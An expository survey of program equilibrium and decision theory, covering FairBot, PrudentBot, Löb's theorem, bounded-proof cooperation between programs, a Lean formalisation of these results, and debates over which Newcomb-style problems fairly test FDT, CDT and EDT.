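
In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, two charitable funds each have a final $10,000 to spend on the climate or on cleaning the streets of their own towns. The matching program offers them a solution if each publishes the code of the AI system that manages its money. The program gives the money to the climate if the other fund's code is identical, and otherwise spends it on local streets. If both funds use it, each gets 40,000 units of value.

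If Fund 1 switches to any other program, Fund 2's system will spend its money on Town 2's streets, which are worth nothing to Fund 1. Fund 1 can then get at most 30,000 units, by cleaning its own streets, so it loses at least 10,000 by switching.

In practice, however, the two systems would probably have different code. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that each might contain code specific to its own fund's causes. If one program mentions Town 1 where the other mentions Town 2, the texts differ and both funds clean their streets. The funds could avoid this with a single program that covers both towns and checks which fund it is acting for, but they would have to agree on its exact text in advance.

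### When the same behaviour comes in different code

Even a change that doesn't affect how a program runs will end cooperation. If Bob adds a comment to his matching program, both programs will defect, even though the computer ignores comments. The same happens if he translates the program into another programming language. Cooper and colleagues therefore call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle."

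Howard had already noticed that adding a few spaces would create a separate type of program. In a tournament with five programs of each type, every program would score 17, compared with 27 if all ten were identical. This is no better than if the five programs of the other type always defected. He described cooperating more widely without becoming open to exploitation as a genuine problem.

He suggested that programs could compare only the subroutine that each uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They would then have to check that the rest of the opponent's code follows the subroutine's decision, which takes more than comparing texts. The economist Mikio Nakayama made another early proposal, a "kinship-recognizing program" that cooperates with similar programs as well as exact copies. A designer could also give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but the program would still defect against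 a suitable partner that the designer had not thought of.

Game theorists could still regard the original result as a success. They had asked whether self-interested players could sustain cooperation in a game played once. Strategies form an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing theirs alone, regardless of how the players came to choose matching ones. Kalai and colleagues compare choosing matching strategies to a sale in an estate agent's office full of contracts, which goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but fairly likely to if they can talk first. Two designers could agree on a program's text in the same way. Game theorists Conitzer and Oesterheld nevertheless think the equilibrium's fragility limits its practical relevance.

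Barasz and colleagues, who came to the subject from agent foundations, objected mainly to the need for prior agreement. They wanted an agent that could work out for itself whether to cooperate with a stranger, but the matching program does not predict what its opponent will do and leaves that reasoning to its designer. It also fails to capture Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, in which players cooperate because they reason alike, even if they express their reasoning differently. Barasz and colleagues therefore turned to programs such as FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

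## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will

When two programs like FairBot play each other, each one's decision depends on a proof about the other's. This reasoning seems circular, but a theorem of logic determines the outcome.

### Peano Arithmetic and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can also express facts about programs, because a program's text can be encoded as a number, called its Gödel number. "This program cooperates when it receives that text" then becomes a statement about numbers. Proofs are texts too, so PA can express the claim that a proof exists. Logicians write □φ for "φ is provable in PA" and call □ the provability operator.

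Mathematicians generally believe that PA is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. If PA is sound, then □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ") holds for every statement φ. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ, so it cannot prove this implication for every statement.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe an example from the logician Raymond Smullyan, in which a cure works if the patient believes it will. A patient who knows this, and whose reasoning follows the rules of Peano arithmetic (PA), will come to believe that the cure will work, and so it will.

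The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, which says "If PA proves Ψ, then φ." The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists. Suppose PA proves Ψ. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that Ψ has a proof, and from these two facts it derives φ. The theorem assumes that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. So if PA proves Ψ, then φ is true, which is what Ψ states. This argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves Ψ, and hence φ.

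Gödel's result that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. If PA could prove that it contains no proof of 0 = 1, it would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1.

### FairBot and the five-line proof

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot as follows:

```
IF PA proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot" THEN cooperate;
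ELSE defect.
```

FairBot refers to its own code by using the same quining technique as the matching program. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It is also unexploitable. If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent cooperates, and since PA is sound, the opponent does.

When two FairBots play each other, each acts correctly whether both cooperate or both defect, so their choice is harder to work out. Running the opponent's code would not help, because each program would run the other forever.

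Suppose Alice and Bob have each written a FairBot, in different code. Barasz and colleagues prove in five lines that each program cooperates with the other, and credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

| | What PA proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | From line 1 |
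| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof that both cooperate yields a proof for each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | From lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

Line 4 expresses the circle as a conditional statement: if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then both do. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves unconditionally that both cooperate. Each program then cooperates because there is a proof that the other will.

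Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. A player gets 4 points only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens, so no program scores more against FairBot than the 3 points for mutual cooperation.

The proof does not involve comparing the two programs' texts, so Bob can add comments to his program, or write it in another language, without losing Alice's cooperation. The programs can even use proof systems that contradict each other, such as PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and PA plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. Both systems still contain everything that PA proves, including the five lines above. In a workshop version of the work, LaVictoire, Christiano, Herreshoff and colleagues (2014) stressed that such agents cooperate "without any prior coordination". This answers their main objection to the matching program.

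### Why the circle does not end in defection

A similar argument for mutual defection fails at its first step, the claim that if PA proves that Bob's program defects, then Alice's program defects. Alice's program defects unless PA proves that Bob's program cooperates, so the claim is true if PA is consistent and therefore never proves both. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the claim.

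Barasz and colleagues trace the asymmetry to FairBot's "positive criterion for action". FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. A proof of cooperation can therefore bring about the cooperation it predicts, but a proof of defection has no such effect because it plays no part in FairBot's decision.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 points against CooperateBot, when it could safely defect and get 4. Barasz and colleagues don't think this is to FairBot's credit, though some readers may. They argue that many things that behave like CooperateBot are not agents to whom anyone owes anything. One example is a cold virus, whose host is deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. This has the structure of a Prisoner's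 Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. Barasz and colleagues add that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour.

Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if an opponent passes two tests:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

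PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot passes both tests, but CooperateBot fails the second because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

The second test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but ruling out a proof that it cooperates requires the assumption that PA is consistent, which PA+1 includes. PrudentBot's defection against DefectBot also depends on the absence of a proof, so if the second test used PA alone, PrudentBot would fail it, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

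If an opponent passes the second test, the first test is circular in the same way as before, and Löb's theorem implies that the two programs cooperate. The table gives the row program's payoff against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

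Among these four programs, PrudentBot gets the highest available payoff against every opponent. It isn't the best program in general, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes some feature of its behaviour.

PrudentBot can also reject suitable partners. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is there only one FairBot?* considers a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copies, but PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. To do so, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which is impossible. Barasz and colleagues note that using a still stronger system in the second test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

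PrudentBot's decision depends partly on how its opponent acts towards DefectBot, a third program that isn't in the game. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program that decides only by what PA can prove about its opponents' actions needs some check of this kind if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose that such a program, X, considers only how its opponent acts towards X, and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then cooperates with X, and PA can prove this too. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X therefore has the same information about both opponents and must cooperate with both. PrudentBot can distinguish them only because FairBot defects against DefectBot, while CooperateBot cooperates with it.

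### Programs with a limited search

Nobody could run FairBot as defined. If PA contains no proof that the opponent cooperates, a program looking for one would search forever and never defect. A real program has to stop searching at some point.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues compare it with CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

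When two DupocBots play each other, the natural guess is that both searches for a proof fail. The first program would seem to need a proof that the second will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on, and no proof of limited length could contain an endless chain. At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of around 100 computer science graduate students and academics what the programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted defection.

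The two programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which Critch (2016) had proved. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement that depends on the limit, such as "two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose that the proof system can show, for all sufficiently large *k*, that *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then the system can prove *p*(*k*) outright for all *k* above some threshold. The proof uses a self-referring sentence in place of the endless chain. It fits within the limit because a single argument covers every large *k*, and applying it to a particular limit adds only the few characters needed to write that number. Even a billion has only ten digits.

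The same theorem shows that two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more lenient than FairBot because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. CupodBot defects when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so a proof that both programs defect would cause both to defect. This confirms that two FairBots cooperate because cooperation is the action for which they require a proof.

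The results extend to programs that cooperate with some probability rather than with certainty. Critch and colleagues describe one that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. For large *k*, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80% when *q* is 90%. If their random choices are independent, the probability is *q*², or 81%.

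The wrong guesses also matter for game theory, because program equilibrium assumes that designers know how each pair of programs would play. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to treat designers as being in equilibrium if they cannot foresee the result of a single match. They therefore want to study how programs interact before asking which ones people would submit.

### Institutions as programs

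Critch and colleagues present their programs as models of institutions, whose rules and procedures outsiders can sometimes read. An institution resembles DupocBot if its policies and culture lead it to cooperate once it knows that the other side will. Two such institutions could inspect each other and attach their findings to a signed "cooperative affidavit". In it, they would predict that both will cooperate, because both can read the prediction and are disposed to act on it. This argument is circular, but in a way that Löb's theorem allows. The affidavit would not be a contract, and nobody would enforce it.

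Other institutions may resemble CupodBot and get along mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to expect betrayal. Greater openness could start a self-fulfilling prophecy of conflict. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to consider adopting policies more like DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings.

This advice goes well beyond the theorems. Barasz and colleagues had written that their programs might be more like governments and corporations than like individual people, but that applying the results to such institutions would not be straightforward. The affidavit is also simpler than the proof behind it, because it refers directly to itself, whereas the proof of Löb's theorem uses the auxiliary sentence Ψ. The first of the ten open problems that Critch and colleagues list is whether a proof like the affidavit exists.

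*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) later explained a more intuitive argument, based on a lemma by James Payor, that also works for larger groups. Call a group trustworthy if a proof that everyone in it cooperates would lead everyone to cooperate. Suppose that the members cooperate whenever they can prove that the group is trustworthy. If there is a proof that everyone cooperates, there is also a proof that the group is trustworthy, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is true. By assumption, everyone then cooperates. This proves that the group is trustworthy, so everyone cooperates. The companion post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, gives the argument in about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

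### DupocBot against CupodBot

The third problem on the list was what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are nearly mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions, and DupocBot is unexploitable, so it cannot be the one that cooperates. The symmetry is imperfect because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code does not swap them in the proof system it uses, and a proof about one action might be longer than the matching proof about the other.

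In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) closed this gap by defining a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They added two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They included the axiom in both orders. Exchanging the two symbols throughout any proof in this system gives a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with exactly the same length. They had to treat the names of programs inside the proofs with special care, because exchanging the symbols in a program's name has to produce the name of the exchanged program.

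Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in both programs turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. Each search succeeds or fails just as it did before, so each exchanged program takes the opposite action to the original. But the exchanged match is just the original match with the players' positions swapped, which means DupocBot and CupodBot must take opposite actions against each other. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the usual payoffs, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0.

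This result holds for every limit *k*, however small, unlike those that rely on Löb's theorem, but it depends on the proof system. Critch and colleagues had posed the problem for a broad class of systems, and the exchange could change the length of a proof in one that defined cooperation as 0 and defection as 1.

### What the Lean proofs established

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of them over about two months. A reader needs to trust only the checker, an existing library of logic and ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean, not the agents. More than half of the lines establish a single fact, that the proof system can verify its own proofs with further proofs of reasonable length. Critch and colleagues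 had assumed a stronger version of this fact.

The formalisation covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself. It determines the outcome of 69 and shows that the other nine depend on unsolved questions about the length of proofs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes another Lean library with nine programs and proofs written by hand for all 45 pairings. An AI system then proved 40 of the 45 results again on its own.

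Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier work. Critch and colleagues had introduced DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. With a large enough limit, DIMCID actually defects against every program. If it finds a proof of the statement, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the statement is true whatever the opponent does. Because a proof of the statement would make the statement true, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

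The agent in *Embedded Agency* that takes $5 instead of $10 fails in the same way. A related program, CIMCIC, avoids this failure. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Finding that proof makes CIMCIC cooperate, so the statement can be true only if the opponent cooperates too. Critch and colleagues showed that CIMCIC cooperates with itself and with DupocBot.

The correction also settled another of the ten problems, since DupocBot and DIMCID must both defect when they meet. Another problem was whether PrudentBot has a version with a limited search. Barasz and colleagues had said that all their programs and theorems would carry over with suitable limits, but Critch and colleagues were less sure. Duclaux and colleagues found that a limited PrudentBot exists and defects against CooperateBot as intended, but they could not determine whether it cooperates with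 its own copy or with DupocBot.

The difficulty is that PrudentBot's second test requires a proof that another program's search will fail, and such a proof may be longer than the search allows. For example, suppose a program looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. It therefore defects. If a proof of every failed search fitted within that search's own limit, the program could find a proof that it defects, which is impossible.

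The original PrudentBot gets around this by using PA+1. Programs with a limit on proof length can only raise that limit, and Duclaux and colleagues gave both of PrudentBot's tests the same limit. Whether two copies cooperate then depends on the length of the system's proof that it contains no contradiction below a given length, and nobody knows whether that proof is short enough.

### Perfect exchange of code and impossibly long searches

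Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. They regard the theorems as evidence that a better approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical. FairBot does more of its own reasoning than the matching program, but its code contains no payoffs. It follows a fixed rule that its designer chose, and would do so even in a game where cooperating made no sense.

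The most artificial assumption, in their view, is that the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability. FairBot's safety depends on this assumption, because FairBot proves things only about the code it receives. The code must also be simple enough to analyse. DupocBot defects against an opponent that would have cooperated if the opponent's code is too complicated for DupocBot's search to find a proof. Critch and colleagues present this as a useful incentive to write code that others can check. For the neural networks in current AI systems, the need for simple code would probably rule out cooperation altogether. Duclaux and colleagues also see a wide gap between their "toy programs" and large language models, and hope that research on how such models work internally will help to narrow it.

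Barasz and colleagues also note that even the limited versions might need "intractably long computations". For simplicity, Critch and colleagues have their programs try every possible text in alphabetical order. With 100 printable characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 characters, far more than any computer could check. The order of the search does not affect the theorem, however, and two DupocBots that happened to try the right proof first would cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that, with a well-guided search, two DupocBots could finish on an ordinary computer, and they list this among their open problems. Duclaux and colleagues also determined what the programs would do by proving theorems about them, without running the searches.

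## Which decision problems are a fair test of a decision theory

One way to compare two decision theories is to put a follower of each in the same situation and see who ends up with more. Anyone who uses this method has to say which problems are fair, because someone can always invent a situation that arbitrarily favours one theory.

### The argument from winning

One-boxers tend to leave Newcomb's problem rich, so they ask two-boxers why they aren't rich too if they are so smart. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, turns this challenge into a general method for choosing a decision theory. He would adopt whichever theory maximises expected utility most effectively and set aside the metaphysics.

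The usual reply goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays for irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), arguing that two-boxers never had a choice about the million.

Lewis wanted one-boxers to accept this moral too, so he looked for a case in which EDT's followers would be the ones who choose rationally and end up poor. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then people who take one box can expect a million, so EDT recommends it. The same happens if the choice is taking both. If EDT is indifferent, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so EDT isn't indifferent. Every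 case leads to a contradiction, so no predictor could carry out this policy.

A predictor could still punish EDT's followers by surprise, but two-boxers in Newcomb's problem know what to expect. Lewis concluded that the argument was a standoff, because both sides can consistently keep their view of whether one-boxers' riches prove that they chose well.

### Paying for an action and paying for a way of deciding

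Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some decision problems are not a fair test of who chose well. They imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor pays them and nobody else, they will get rich, but nobody should copy them. Defenders of CDT can say that Newcomb's predictor similarly favours one-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, regardless of how or why they do it. They would agree that she was being unfair if she scanned an agent's brain and punished it for following CDT.

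They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. This excludes payments for following a particular theory or for what the agent would do in some other problem, such as a million dollars for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It allows payments that depend on what the agent would do in circumstances within the same problem that never arise.

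For example, a blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts the victim will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay once the program is running, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so she blackmails them. FDT's followers refuse, so she usually leaves them alone. If she has a probability *e* of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay, refusing costs $1,000,000 × *e* on average, and FDT recommends refusing as long as *e* is below 0.1%.

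Yudkowsky and Soares know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. But they admit that they lack a satisfactory formal definition of fairness, which they would need to test the claim systematically.

### Two problems that seem fair

Five years earlier, drnickbone, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, described two awkward cases in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012). TDT, or timeless decision theory, is Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, and the same reasoning applies to FDT.

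In the first problem, the predictor truthfully announces that she has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and left it empty if the agent took both. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual.

| | Simulated agent took one box | Simulated agent took both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

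The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent knows that the simulated agent reasons exactly as it does, so the two must choose alike. The TDT agent can therefore get either $1,000,000 or $1,000, and it takes one box. Followers of any other theory can work out that the simulated agent took one box and that the million is there. They take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If the transparent box held $999,000, they would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

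In the second problem, one of ten numbered boxes contains $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one box. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box it was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if several tied. Ten probabilities that add up to 100% cannot all be above 10%, so a TDT agent has at most a 10% chance of winning. It can reach 10% by choosing each box with equal probability, which makes all the boxes tie and puts the money in box 1. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's best chance would fall to 0.1%, while other agents would still be certain to win.

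Both problems seem fair because the predictor never examines the real agent. Everyone finds the same boxes with the same contents, and the payoff depends only on which boxes they take. The first problem is more equal in this respect than Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers usually find an empty box. A TDT agent gets less than everyone else, though as much as any TDT agent could. In the first problem, TDT couldn't do better by recommending both boxes, because the simulated agent would then have taken both as well, and the real one would get only $1,000.

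### Can a definition exclude them?

In the second problem, randomising gives TDT at most a 10% chance of winning. One commenter proposed weakening the predictor so that she could observe only a sample of simulated choices. Chance would then decide which box came up least often, and agents using rival theories could no longer count on winning with box 1. drnickbone replied that the predictor could run a billion simulations and treat any insignificant differences as ties.

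Another commenter pointed out that in the second problem, followers of any theory can be outdone by a rival with enough computing time to simulate them. Giving the losing agent more time would not help, because the more reliably it settled on one box, the more certain the predictor would be to put the money in another. In the first problem, a follower of CDT doesn't need to know what the simulated agent did, because it takes both boxes regardless.

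Commenters compared this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, and adding that statement as an axiom produces a new system that leaves another one unproved. Similarly, if a theory is revised to handle its own version of drnickbone's problem, a predictor can simulate the revised theory instead. So there may be no theory that beats every rival on all such problems.

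Others objected that the problems discriminate against TDT by naming it. Suppose Alice and Bob are TDT agents whose code is identical except for a comment giving their names, and the predictor reveals that she simulated Alice. Alice has to take one box. Bob can see that the simulated program isn't his, so he can take both and get $1,000 more than Alice because of an irrelevant comment.

drnickbone worried that agents who distinguished themselves from near-copies in this way would also stop cooperating with them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, like the matching program. The commenter who introduced Alice and Bob thought they could avoid this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each faces a program that differs from its own only in the name, so their positions are symmetrical and they can cooperate. In the predictor's problem their positions differ, because the simulated program is Alice's own but not Bob's.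 This solution requires the predictor to reveal the code, however. If she says only that the simulated agent used TDT, Bob can't rule out that he is the simulation.

One could define a problem as unfair if it involves simulating a particular theory, but it may be hard to tell whether a predictor's calculations amount to such a simulation. Another version of the first problem avoids singling out TDT. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. TDT agents take one box and get $500,000 on average. CDT agents take both and average $501,000, because they have the same chance of a full box and always collect the extra $1,000.

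CDT's higher payoff here is a poor reason to think it gives better advice. Whichever choice the other theory recommends, a theory's followers get $499,000 more on average if it recommends one box than if it recommends both. CDT's followers come out ahead only because TDT's recommendation to take one box fills the box for everyone half the time, and CDT's recommendation never fills it. An agent can do as well as possible for itself and still end up with less than a rival who benefits from its behaviour.

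Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a game with a similar structure, in which players are punished for making the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent. FDT's followers always lose. They suggest that a fair comparison would test CDT's followers against a copy of a CDT agent. This approach favours FDT in drnickbone's first problem. A simulated CDT agent takes both boxes, so CDT's followers get $1,000 in their version, while FDT's followers get $1,000,000 in theirs. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to find the corresponding version of a problem in general, or whether one always exists.

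### Did the two-boxers have an equal chance?

Many philosophers think that Newcomb's problem is an unfair comparison of one-boxers and two-boxers. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells, 2019) compares it with a game in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people usually take one box and green-eyed people usually take both. The blue-eyed people get rich, although those who take one box give up $1,000 for nothing. Now suppose that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have. Wells thinks that the one-boxers, like the blue-eyed people, get rich because they were given a better opportunity.

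Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that nobody chooses their eye colour, but an agent has a say in its own action. Wells can answer that the scan is over before anyone acts.

Both sides could agree that comparing winnings is fair only if the agents' circumstances are alike, apart from their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. They disagree about what "make a difference" means. If it means "cause", the contents of the box are part of the circumstances, so the two-boxers had worse luck and the comparison is unfair. If a decision can also make a difference by being evidence of the contents, or through the link that FDT draws between an agent and an accurate model of it, then the contents depend on the decision and the comparison is fair. So people need a view about which decision theory is right before they can say whether the test is fair.

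Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem. He had reviewed their paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. If "depends only on the agent's behaviour" means evidential dependence, he writes, EDT will often beat FDT. He adds that defenders of CDT will say the payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control. He could vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but that reading seemed to him tailored to FDT.

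Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe reminds Erica of a game with transparent boxes, in which Erica found the million missing while their friend Fred saw a million and left the $1,000 beside it. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, although he ended up richer than she did. She says she and Fred faced different choices because they saw different things. Chloe thinks the same reasoning excuses her for ending up poorer than Erica, who had more money in front of her. She concludes that rationality shows in the wealth people create over the long run rather than in the wealth they end up with.

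### Games in which EDT loses

Wells also looked for the case that Lewis had failed to find, in which EDT's followers end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A reliable predictor turns on a light if the box holds the cheque and he expects the agent to take it for free. He turns the light off if the box holds the invoice and he expects her to pay. In the other two cases he tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

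EDT recommends that anyone who looks at the light pay $3,000 for a box they could take for free, which seems absurd. Assume that the predictor is always right. Suppose first that the light is on. If the agent pays, the predictor must have expected her to, and he would then have turned the light on only if the box held the cheque. Paying therefore indicates a certain gain of $3,000, while taking the box for free indicates a two-thirds chance of the cheque and an average gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, paying indicates an average loss of about $3,667, and taking the box for free indicates a certain loss of $4,000.

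The agent can foresee this. Before she looks, taking the box for free gains $1,000 on average and paying for it loses $2,000 on average. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT with the same chance of a cheque takes the box for free whether or not the light is on, and gains $1,000 on average.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replied that Wells had not described a single decision problem in which EDT does worse. He derived four possible problems from the example and argued that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes Ahmed's complaint to be that the two agents expect to behave differently later, so they don't start from the same position. He doubts that one-boxers can use this defence, because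 in Newcomb's problem, too, a follower of CDT expects an empty box and a follower of EDT expects a full one.

Weatherson's own example avoids the complaint. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly says "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted the agent's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The demon wants to guess correctly. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

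| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, EDT evaluates each answer as if the demon had predicted it. Saying Down reveals the result of the coin toss and gets 44, while saying Up leaves the demon to guess at random and gets 34 on average, so EDT recommends Down. Its followers always reveal the result and get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up both times. Its followers never reveal the result and average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

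This result depends on the 400, but the 400 doesn't affect the choice after tails, which is the only place where the theories differ. If it were below 60, EDT's followers would be richer. In Weatherson's view, the argument from winning identifies the theory that would have been best to adopt at the start, whereas EDT and CDT are theories of what to choose at each step. EDT's defenders therefore can't consistently use the argument, though Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is wrong.

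He leaves open whether defenders of FDT can, and cites a later case for the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *Journal of Philosophy*). FDT seems better placed. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, a rule for what to do after each observation. In Weatherson's game, the best policy is to say Up both times. In Wells's game, no policy affects the coin, so the best policy is to take the box without paying the fee.

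### The best agent to build and the best thing to do

Schwarz objects to judging actions by the policies they belong to. Suppose a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and nobody will blackmail him again. FDT tells him to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. Among people who face this choice, those who pay do far better.

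FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes the threats they never receive. Schwarz agrees that these avoided threats matter to an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but the engineer might still prefer a CDT agent with different values. A CDT agent that cared about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own would cooperate with the twin, and one with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer.

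A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the cases where FDT does worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rare if she is merely reliable. Schwarz granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thought it more appropriate to compare results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He admitted he couldn't prove this was the right test.

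He also described a case where he thought FDT does not do better in any sense. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have the child. A man who follows CDT and has the same kind of father stays childless and is happier.

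The father has the same role as the simulated agent in drnickbone's first problem. His use of FDT benefits a son who follows another theory, without the son giving anything up. If the problem were changed so that father and son always followed the same theory, a son who followed CDT would probably never have been born.

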